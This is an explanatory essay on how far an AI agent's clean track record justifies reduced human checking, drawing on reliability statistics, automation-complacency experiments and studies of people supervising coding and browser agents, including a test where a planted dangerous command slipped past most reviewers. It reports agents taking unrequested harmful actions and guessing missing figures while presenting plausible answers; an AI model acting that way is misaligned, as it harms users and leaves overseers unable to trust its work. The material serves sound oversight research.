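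A clean record can make it more likely that an agent is the worse of two types. The bookkeeper's agent might be one of two types, which she at first thinks equally likely. One fails on 1% of matches, scattered at random. The other misreads 2% of supplier layouts and gets every invoice from those suppliers wrong, so its failure rate is twice as high. The scattered type would get through 200 matches without an error 13% of the time. The clumped type would do so 82% of the time, because the matches come from ten suppliers and it only has to read those ten layouts correctly. After 200 matches without an error, she should be 86% sure that she has the clumped type.

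*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds the same effect in formal safety assessment. When a cautious assessor has only weak evidence about how test results depend on one another, more clean tests can eventually lower her confidence that the system meets its target. The remedy is a more varied record. The bookkeeper would learn more from the invoices of ten new suppliers than from another 200 invoices from her current ones.

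### From one output to many

A low failure rate per action adds up over many actions. Taneja and Weber point out that an agent that fails 0.5% of the time will average five failures in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. For the bookkeeper, five wrong matches cost less than checking all 1,000. But if she has promised the owner a year without a wrong payment, a 0.5% failure rate is too high.

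To promise a 95% chance of no error in 1,000 matches, she would need a failure rate of about one in 19,500, and it would take about 58,000 clean results for the 95% bound to fall that low. She can also use the Beta-binomial model to forecast results directly. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* results are all clean after *N* clean ones is (*N* + 1) / (*N* + *m* + 1). After 200 clean matches, she has about an even chance of another 200 and a 17% chance of another 1,000.

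A similar problem arises when one person judges many records. Each test at 95% confidence wrongly exempts up to one in 20 agents whose failure rate is right at the tolerated limit. Taneja and Weber calculate that a user with 100 separate records should expect about five wrong exemptions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. This worst case assumes that all 100 fail at the tolerated rate, and there will be fewer mistakes if most fail much less often. A user who wants no more than a 5% chance of any mistake across the 100 can allow each record a 0.05% chance. At a tolerated failure rate of 5%, each record then needs 149 clean results instead of 59.

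People also judge many records at once when they compare agents before choosing one. A firm that tries 20 agents, each of which fails 5% of the time, has a 63% chance of finding at least one with 59 clean results in a row. If the firm hires that agent without taking the other 19 into account, it will mistake luck for reliability.

### Failures too rare for experience to rule out

The bookkeeper's firm could lose $200,000 if the agent emptied its account, and the break-even rate for that loss was one in 40,000. She would need almost 120,000 clean payments to bring the 95% bound down to that level. At 12,000 payments a year, that would take about ten years.

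Safety engineers met the same difficulty with aircraft. The usual requirement for the most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That may sound excessive, but with 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a spell of perfect operation shows about a system like this. They assumed that failures come at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts out knowing nothing about the rate. If the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is then

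*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, somebody would first have to watch it run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

A strong prior can make up for limited testing, but then the confidence comes mainly from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer who can test the program for only 1,000 hours must start with roughly even odds that it will last a million hours in order to end with even odds. A development method's good record doesn't make its next success nearly certain either. If a method has produced ten reliable systems out of ten, an observer who started with a uniform prior should still give it a one in twelve chance of failing on the eleventh.

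Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion by a different method. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

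Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as flying it. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing time drops to 1.3 years. For one input a month, it drops to 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside as untypical of real-time control, but an agent that matches invoices is much closer to this exception than to an autopilot. The firm could run many copies of the agent on invented invoices in a test account instead of waiting ten years for 120,000 payments.

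In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that checks the answers, limit what such a test can prove. If there is a 1% chance that the checking program overlooks the error that empties the account, running more simulated payments will not remove that doubt. The invented invoices must also contain the oddities that set off the error, which are hard to include if nobody has thought of them. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

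Designers can also lower the reliability they require of the software. The British nuclear plant Sizewell B has a computerized system for shutting down the reactor, which was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts could not agree that the evidence showed the system to be that reliable. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 was enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler backup system built without software. Extensive testing later supported that figure. A bank's limit on transfers similarly reduces how reliable the bookkeeper needs to be.

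### Adding other evidence cautiously

Much of what people know about a system comes from sources other than its record, such as its design, the developer's tests or experience with an earlier version. All of this belongs in the prior, but few experts can say how probable they think each possible failure rate is. An engineer may be able to say only that she is 99% sure the failure rate is below one in 2,000.

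Conservative Bayesian inference needs no more than that. It considers every prior that agrees with what the engineer is willing to say and reports the worst conclusion that any of them supports. Bishop and colleagues worked this out for a single statement, that the failure rate is at most *y* with a confidence of 1 − *x*. Before any results come in, the worst prior puts the whole of her confidence on a failure rate of exactly *y* and the whole of her doubt on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next task is then

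*x* + *y* − *xy*

For the engineer who is 99% sure the rate is one in 2,000, this is 1.05%, about 21 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that she is wrong.

Clean results reduce that doubt quickly, because a system that always fails cannot produce any. Under the worst prior, her doubt must now fall on a failure rate low enough to fit the record but high enough to do harm. After 50 clean tasks, the worst case is down to 0.057%, only slightly above one in 2,000.

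Suppose the bookkeeper has good grounds to be 90% sure that her agent fails at most 0.5% of the time. The worst-case chance of failure is 10.45% before she has any results, about 0.87% after ten clean matches, and 0.52% after 200. With that belief she could stop checking after ten matches, although ten results alone leave a bound of 25.9%. Nearly all of the assurance comes from her prior evidence. The calculation uses her 90% as stated and is conservative only about what she hasn't specified, so if she took that figure from a sales brochure, the result is only as reliable as the brochure.

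However long the record, the worst case never falls below *y* unless the expert states a further belief. Bishop and colleagues consider one such belief, that the system may have no faults. If the engineer gives this a 50% chance, her worst case after 1,000 clean tasks is 0.019%, compared with 0.050% without that belief. The belief can be reasonable for a short program whose correctness somebody has checked mathematically, such as the code that enforces a transfer limit. It is much harder to defend for an agent that interprets whatever documents suppliers send.

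More cautious assumptions can also greatly increase the number of clean tasks needed. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the uniform prior led to a requirement of 4,602. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst case for everything else. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000 tasks, depending on the ranges and on how far ahead the assessor wanted to predict. Most of the apparent strength of the original result had come from the prior's smooth shape, which nobody had evidence for.

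Aviation regulators have to approve a new type of airliner after only about 1,000 test flights, though it may make 100 million or more over its lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers an explanation of why certification works anyway. The test flights, together with strong confidence that the software has no serious faults, can't establish that the whole fleet will be safe for decades, but they can support a prediction for a few aircraft over the next six months. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the following six. The paper calls this bootstrapping, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that applies the idea to the gradual release of self-driving cars.

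The bookkeeper can reason the same way. With 200 clean matches and a uniform prior, she has a 90% chance that the next 22 are clean too. Once she knows that they were, the next stretch can be slightly longer. But she has to find out how each stretch went, and a wrongly matched invoice can sit unnoticed in the books for months, while a serious failure in flight rarely escapes notice.

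## What happens to people's checking as good results accumulate?

The calculations so far have used a fixed detection rate of 80% for the bookkeeper, no matter how many matches she has already read. As good results accumulate, real reviewers check fewer outputs and often notice less in the ones they do check. Checking fewer outputs can be a sound response to evidence, but noticing less is harder to defend because the reviewer still spends time on the check and gets little for it.

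### What usage data show

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which in early 2026 asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of its turns (a turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

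Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise an agent as good results accumulate. Someone who approves every action can object before it happens and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Figures from the company's own staff fit this account. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which gave them good reason to intervene less, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

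However, the comparison of new and experienced users is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. Such keen users may have wanted to let the agent work freely from the beginning, and more cautious people may never have reached 750 sessions. Some new users had probably not found the setting yet.

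Interruptions are ambiguous too. Only 32% of them supplied missing context or corrected the agent. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Longer turns also raise the rate of interruptions per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a request from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve. Expertise there means knowledge of the task, not time spent with the agent. But if experience with the agent lengthened turns as much, interruptions would have fallen from one per 100 actions to one per 133, even though they rose from 5% to 9% of turns.

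The same study suggests that people may reasonably check less as their own skill improves. Novices' sessions succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. A user who learns to give better instructions will see fewer failures even if the agent stays the same.

In August 2026, Anthropic concluded from the 97% approval rate for permission requests that many users approve them by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't establish it. Suppose that three in every hundred requests are objectionable. A perfect reviewer approves the other 97. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects three at random also approves 97, but on average catches only 3% of the objectionable ones.

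The contrast with plans, of which users reject 39%, isn't conclusive either. People may read plans more attentively, but they also have more reason to object to them. A user who rejects a plan may have found a mistake or may just want something else built. In Anthropic's study of expertise, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some time switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have openly reduced their reviewing, but we can't tell from the settings whether they did so because they had learned that the agent was reliable or because they were tired of clicking.

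### Following the same reviewers

Comparing new users with experienced ones means comparing different people. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by following the same 400 reviewers over about seven months of 2025. The reviewers worked on public software projects, where a contributor submits a change as a "pull request" and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, and together they had written 11,429 reviews.

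The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's work to 36.8% in the later half. When Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done, approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, approvals of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

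Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than learning, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that a reviewer who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more and still inspect as closely as before. But reviewers comment mostly when they find something to criticize, so better code draws fewer comments even from a reviewer who inspects it as closely as ever. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code.

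They also tried to separate reviewers' experience from the date, and found that growing experience predicted approval while the date hardly did. This is some evidence that better agents aren't the whole explanation. But a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, so ten or twenty reviews per person can't separate the two cleanly. The median time between submission and review, which grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, doesn't help either, because nobody knows how much of it reviewers spent reading.

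More usage data of this kind won't resolve the question, because the logs don't record which outputs were faulty. Experimenters who plant the faults themselves know which outputs are faulty and can count how many people notice.

### When a machine rarely fails

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment in 1993 as *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Across two experiments, forty people used the flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson later modeled, which has steering, fuel and engine-gauge tasks. The system's reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

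People whose automation behaved the same way throughout caught 33% of its failures, while people whose automation varied caught 82%. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. Consistency seems to have dulled people's attention even when the automation performed badly, since the constant groups included people whose system missed almost half of all malfunctions. A simple account of learning would instead predict that people relax only when a system proves good.

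When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the automation was. A good record mattered when the steering and fuel tasks competed for their attention. Other work competes for attention in almost any office too, and people usually delegate work to an agent so they can get on with something else.

In that simulation, even the reliable automation failed twice in ten minutes, far more often than most equipment does. For *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People doing several tasks at once were more likely to miss the failure if it came near the end of the session than near the beginning. Bailey and Scerbo tested still more reliable systems in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (2007).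 As reliability increased, people trusted the systems more and caught fewer of the remaining failures.

The percentages don't carry over to AI agents. A faulty gauge reading in the simulation disappeared after ten seconds, while an invoice match stays on the screen as long as the bookkeeper needs it. The participants also lost nothing when they missed a failure. As Moray argued, part of the decline is a sensible use of limited attention. That explanation fits the comparison between constant and variable automation less well, because the people with constant but poor automation had much to gain by looking.

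### Rare faults are easier to miss

In the flight simulation, people missed failures partly because they were looking at something else. People also miss rare things that are in front of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. The rare tools were no harder to see, but people decided more quickly that there was nothing there.

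Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it again among people who labeled images. When targets were rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one version, where 10% of images contained the target, the average labeler missed more than half of those targets.

To address this, a firm could have several people check each output and go with the majority. Combining judgments reduced errors in most of the conditions. But if each person misses more than half of the faults, a majority vote will miss even more than one person would. Three independent reviewers who each miss 30% of faults will miss about 22% by majority vote, but if each misses 60%, the majority will miss about 65%.

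The low-prevalence effect is partly sensible. Suppose the bookkeeper notices a slightly unusual spelling of a supplier's name, which appears in 90% of wrong matches and 5% of correct ones. If the agent gets one match in ten wrong, a match with the odd spelling has a 67% chance of being wrong. If the agent gets one in a thousand wrong, the chance is under 2%, so she is right to be less alarmed.

She should still look again, though. A second look costs $4 and, at her usual detection rate, prevents an average loss of about $5.70. If she approves the match because odd spellings have always turned out to be harmless, she is considering how often they signal an error but ignoring how much an error would cost. If she no longer reads far enough to see the spelling, she is considering neither.

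As an agent improves, its errors become rarer, so its user can expect to catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the share of errors she misses rises from 20% to 40%. The number of errors that get past her still falls, from 20 per 1,000 outputs to four. She is much better off, but if she assumed that she still missed only 20% of errors, she would expect two.

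### A dangerous command among harmless ones

In the largest experiment on people supervising an agent, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

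Testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI that screens each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that it would have let through, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

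Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made the automated check the default setting, so it had an interest in a low score for the human reviewers. The test conditions probably lowered that score further. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Under the break-even rule, a person who bears no loss has no reason to read the requests. A programmer guarding her own company's database would presumably do better than 13.6%, though this study doesn't show how much better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, if anything.

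The comparison also leaves out how often the classifier blocks harmless work. Users need to know this to judge it, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and still be useless. At Gusto, a company that adopted the classifier, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less open to these objections, because the setting was equally artificial early and late in a session. It could still partly reflect which testers got through 50 requests, if they were the ones who had been clicking fastest all along. Even if the whole decline is real, it accounts for a small part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before they had seen many harmless ones. Most of them were evidently not reading the requests from the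 start, so the agent's good record can't have caused their initial inattention.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where a person approved the actions and 2.4% of those under the automated check. These sessions are closer to actual work, but people chose which mode to use and may have used each for different jobs. The flagging may also have selected different kinds of session in each mode.

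The bookkeeper's 50-cent glance at each match was worth making at a 1% failure rate as long as it caught 20% of errors. If habit lowers the detection rate to 5%, the glance prevents an average loss of only 20 cents. She would do better to accept the matches unread, and best of all to spend the time carefully checking a few large invoices.

### Errors that look like good work

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were obvious to anyone who read them, but many of an agent's errors are not. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it was wrong and failed the supplied tests, which made the fault obvious. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the tests, so participants could find the fault only by reading the code or trying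 it out. The instructions included a warning that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Participants could have exposed this fault by running the code on a charge and an equal refund, but not by running it on a cancelled charge.

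The order of the tasks hints that vigilance fades quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct output came in between. One correct output would not justify such a large drop in vigilance. Someone who started with a uniform prior and saw one failure and one correct output should still expect half of the agent's outputs to be faulty.

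Dissanayake and colleagues call this finding only suggestive, which seems right because just six people produced those 11 cases. Some faults were also far harder to catch than others, with catch rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task, although the finding held after an adjustment for difficulty. Over the whole experiment, participants did about as well on hidden faults after an obvious failure (40%) as before one (39%).

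People can miss many of an agent's mistakes even before they have a track record to rely on. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

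In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were right. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when the display emphasized the agent's steps, the lowest rate, and 65% when it included a checklist of requirements and assumptions, the highest. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. The third study tested an improved interface built around the checklist. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary display, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a group. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display.

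None of these participants had a long history of good results with the agent, so such a history can't explain the errors they missed. When an experienced user overlooks a subtle error, a manager therefore can't assume that experience made the user careless. The user might have missed it on her first day too, because if an agent's mistakes follow the same sensible-looking steps as its successes, a reviewer has few signs of error to notice at any stage.

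### Learning requires outcomes

People adjust how much they rely on an AI system when they are told whether its answers were right. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI model tried to persuade people of an answer over several rounds. Participants who learned the correct answer after each round came to rely more on a model that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Those who never learned the correct answers were as easily persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right four times.

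Even after four failures that participants knew about, the model still persuaded 61% of those who had been unsure of their own answer. It lost most of its influence only over people who had been very confident beforehand, persuading 21% of them. In one of the experiments, reliance was 83% in the first round, before the model had any record. These were conversations about questions with known answers, and a user may judge an agent's work differently. But the results bear directly on the difference between learning and habit, because a person can become more comfortable with an assistant over many rounds without learning anything about it.

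In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants also saw, halfway through, which of their first three solutions had been right. Afterward, the share of hidden faults they caught and fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They still did some extra checking in about nine cases out of ten, but it exposed the fault more often, and they more often understood what they saw. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain. Although they had learned where to look, they had not learned how often they were wrong, since their average confidence hardly moved, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of five.

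Learning can also give way to habit in the same person. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Real results may have justified stopping. But the user then gathered no new results, and would have felt just as sure if the system had got worse. Another participant recalled how an invented citation had "snapped me out of it", but an error can do that only if the user notices it without checking.

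For the bookkeeper, the year-end statements from her suppliers serve as the feedback did in these experiments. Her own clean results can't fully replace them, because those results include the errors she missed. She is learning from outcomes if she reads the statements and then checks fewer matches. But if she checks fewer because months have passed without a complaint, it matters a great deal whether a supplier would have complained about an error.

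### Twice the output, and no more reversals

The experiments suggest that people who check less will let more faults through, but experience at one company seems to indicate otherwise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of the total.

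The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Even with less review, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly.

This is a different kind of decline from the one in the experiments. The firm's output of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment. Across the firm, the number of changes that received a written human comment must have risen by around two-thirds. The growth in code is enough to explain the decline, though a good track record and fatigue may both have made silent approval easier.

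The flat revert rate is evidence that lighter human review didn't let through a large number of changes that broke the product, because developers would have undone many of them within days. But the share of pull requests that an AI reviewer examined also rose, from about 19% to 84%. The result is therefore evidence about replacing some human review with automated review, and doesn't show what would have happened if nothing had replaced it.

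Reverts also reveal only some of the faults. A developer reverts a change when somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. If she writes a correction instead, the revert count stays the same. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at the usage levels of April 2026, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. He et al. can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They found that in the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they call this test coarse.

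The share of reverted changes can also stay flat while the damage grows. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, which was less than the rise in output, so the share fell. But if every reverted change costs the firm the same amount, its losses from them rose. Many of the AI-written changes were also only a few months old when the data ended. A security hole or a tangled design can go unnoticed for much longer, and He and colleagues say their measures miss such problems.

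The bookkeeper would have the same difficulty if she judged her agent by how many payments suppliers sent back, because her count would miss any double payment that a supplier kept.

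## Can a record be trusted if the reviewer missed errors?

Because the bookkeeper overlooks some errors, they enter her log only at the rate *p* × *d*, the agent's failure rate times her detection rate. Unless another source confirms the matches, the zero-failure bound of 1.49% after 200 clean results is a bound on *p* × *d*. To get a bound on *p*, she has to divide by *d*:

95% upper bound on *p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)) / *d*

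If she catches 80% of errors, the bound rises to 1.9%. If she catches 30%, it rises to about 5%.

Epidemiologists make the same correction when a survey finds no cases. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the plan for an English coronavirus survey, assumed that the test would detect 65% of infections. This was lower than the roughly 70% detected in clinics because people in the survey would take their own swabs. If none of 476 people in an area tested positive, the survey could rule out an infection rate above 1.2%. (The formula above gives just under 1%, and the 1.2% figure fits a stricter 97.5% bound.) The bookkeeper should likewise use the detection rate she achieves in ordinary work, which may be lower than her rate on a quiet morning.

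Dividing by *d* is enough only if she never marks a correct match as wrong. If she does, she can use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI systems that grade other AI systems. In the bookkeeper's terms:

*p* = (share of matches flagged − false-alarm rate) / (*d* − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a reviewer flags 3% of the agent's matches as errors, and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. The agent's failure rate is then about 2.5% if she catches 80% of errors and 6.9% if she catches 30%. The calculation divides by the share of errors she catches minus the share of correct matches she wrongly flags. That difference is small for a poor reviewer, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable.

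An average detection rate can also hide kinds of error that a checker never notices. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that screened the work of transaction agents and recognized only about a fifth of the fault patterns. It concludes that a fault rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate. A judge that recognizes one pattern in five may always miss the other four, and no number of clean results limits how often those occur. The conclusion is too strong, however, if the judge catches a known 20% of all faulty outputs, since 200 clean results would then give an upper bound of 7.4%. If the bookkeeper never checks the currency of a payment, her record contains no evidence about currency errors.

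### How careless checking improves the record

The less carefully she checks, the more likely the agent is to end up with a clean record. The last column of the table shows the chance that an agent with a failure rate of 2% gets through 200 matches without her finding an error.

| Detection rate | 95% upper bound after 200 clean results | Break-even failure rate for a $4 check | Chance of a clean record if the agent fails 2% of the time |
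|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.9% | 1.25% | 4% |
| 30% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 30% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 82% |

Suppose the reviewer tires and her detection rate drops from 80% to 30%. She is now much more likely to find no errors in 200 results in a row. If she takes this as evidence that the agent is reliable and relaxes until she catches only 5% of errors, she will probably find none in the next 200 either. She will then trust the agent more even though it hasn't improved.

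Missed errors can do more harm when an agent gains autonomy for improving, because an agent can appear to improve when its reviewer catches fewer errors. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent more autonomy partly because people correct its work less often than they did three batches earlier. If the agent fails 10% of the time and a tiring reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 30%, she will correct 3% of its outputs instead of 8%, which meets that condition even though the agent has not improved. The system also withdraws autonomy when corrections become frequent, and her inattention makes that less likely. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. They recommend periodically testing reviewers with seeded errors, which are known faults deliberately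 placed among the outputs.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how a mistaken belief about the failure rate affects checking, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but it isolates the effect of underestimating the error rate on missed errors.

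### Why careless checks are also worth less

A bookkeeper who catches only 30% of errors has little evidence that the agent is reliable, but that alone doesn't justify continuing to check, because her checks also prevent fewer losses. If each check still costs $4, the break-even failure rate rises from 1.25% at her usual standard to 3.3%, so checking an agent that fails 2% of the time is no longer worthwhile.

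A check pays for itself if the rate at which checks find errors (*p* × *d*) is above the cost of a check divided by the loss from an error (*c* / *L*), which is 1% here. The log measures *p* × *d* directly, so the reviewer can tell whether her present checks are worthwhile without knowing what share of errors they catch. If they find fewer than one error per hundred matches, they cost more than they save. After 299 checks with no errors found, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below that threshold.

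She can't tell from the log how much she will lose after she stops checking. With a detection rate of 30%, a uniform prior and 200 clean results, she should expect the agent to fail about 1.65% of the time, at an average cost of $6.60 per unchecked match. Another careless check would cost $4 and prevent only $1.98 of that loss. A careful check that catches 80% of errors would also cost $4 but would prevent $5.28, so she should switch to careful checks.

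A reviewer can often raise her detection rate by spending longer on each check. Lijo models checking as a search that a worker continues for as long as it is worth the time. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it escapes. Checking is no longer worth the time when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If errors took ten minutes to find, that threshold would double to 1.7%.

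If a worker knows the agent's error rate and checks each draft for the best length of time, errors get through in 0.85% of drafts however bad the agent is, because the worker checks a worse agent's drafts for longer. Until an agent is good enough to leave unchecked, improving it saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through. Making errors easier to find does reduce them. The rate is exactly constant only under Lijo's assumption about how the chance of finding an error grows with search time, and roughly constant under other assumptions.

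In the same model, trusting an agent too much loses more time than trusting it too little. If a worker believes that an agent that is often wrong fails a tenth as often as it does, she saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall. If she believes it fails ten times as often as it does, she loses about seven minutes.

A screen that puts the invoice beside the bank entry might make checking easier for the bookkeeper, but she would still have to measure whether it helped. The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested let people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy.

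### What approved work leaves out

Suppose the agent gets 3% of matches wrong and the bookkeeper checks every match before it enters the books. In 1,000 matches, the agent makes 30 errors, and she catches 24 and misses six. The owner, who sees only the books, finds an error rate of 0.6% and tells her to stop checking. The error rate in the books then rises to 3%.

Taneja and Weber say this problem applies to their own thresholds for exempting an agent from approval. Their gate restarts its count after a rejection, so a successful run contains only actions that a reviewer approved. The run shows how often things go wrong with a reviewer present, but the user wants to know how often they will go wrong without one. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work that out from the gate's log alone.

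This problem is closely related to what economists and statisticians call selective labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the example of a lender that never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. It proposes comparing decision-makers with different standards. If a firm randomly assigned matches to a strict and a lenient reviewer, how the lenient reviewer's approvals turned out would give some evidence about the matches the strict reviewer held back. The method needs strong assumptions to give an exact answer.

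The bookkeeper is better placed than the lender because she can look up a rejected match and see whether it was wrong. If she records her 24 rejections as failures of the agent, she will estimate a failure rate of 2.4%, and dividing that by her detection rate gives 3%. This corrects the owner's mistake, but her review may also have changed the agent's work. When she rejects a match, the agent may use her correction on the next invoice from the same supplier. Without her, it could repeat the error 19 more times.

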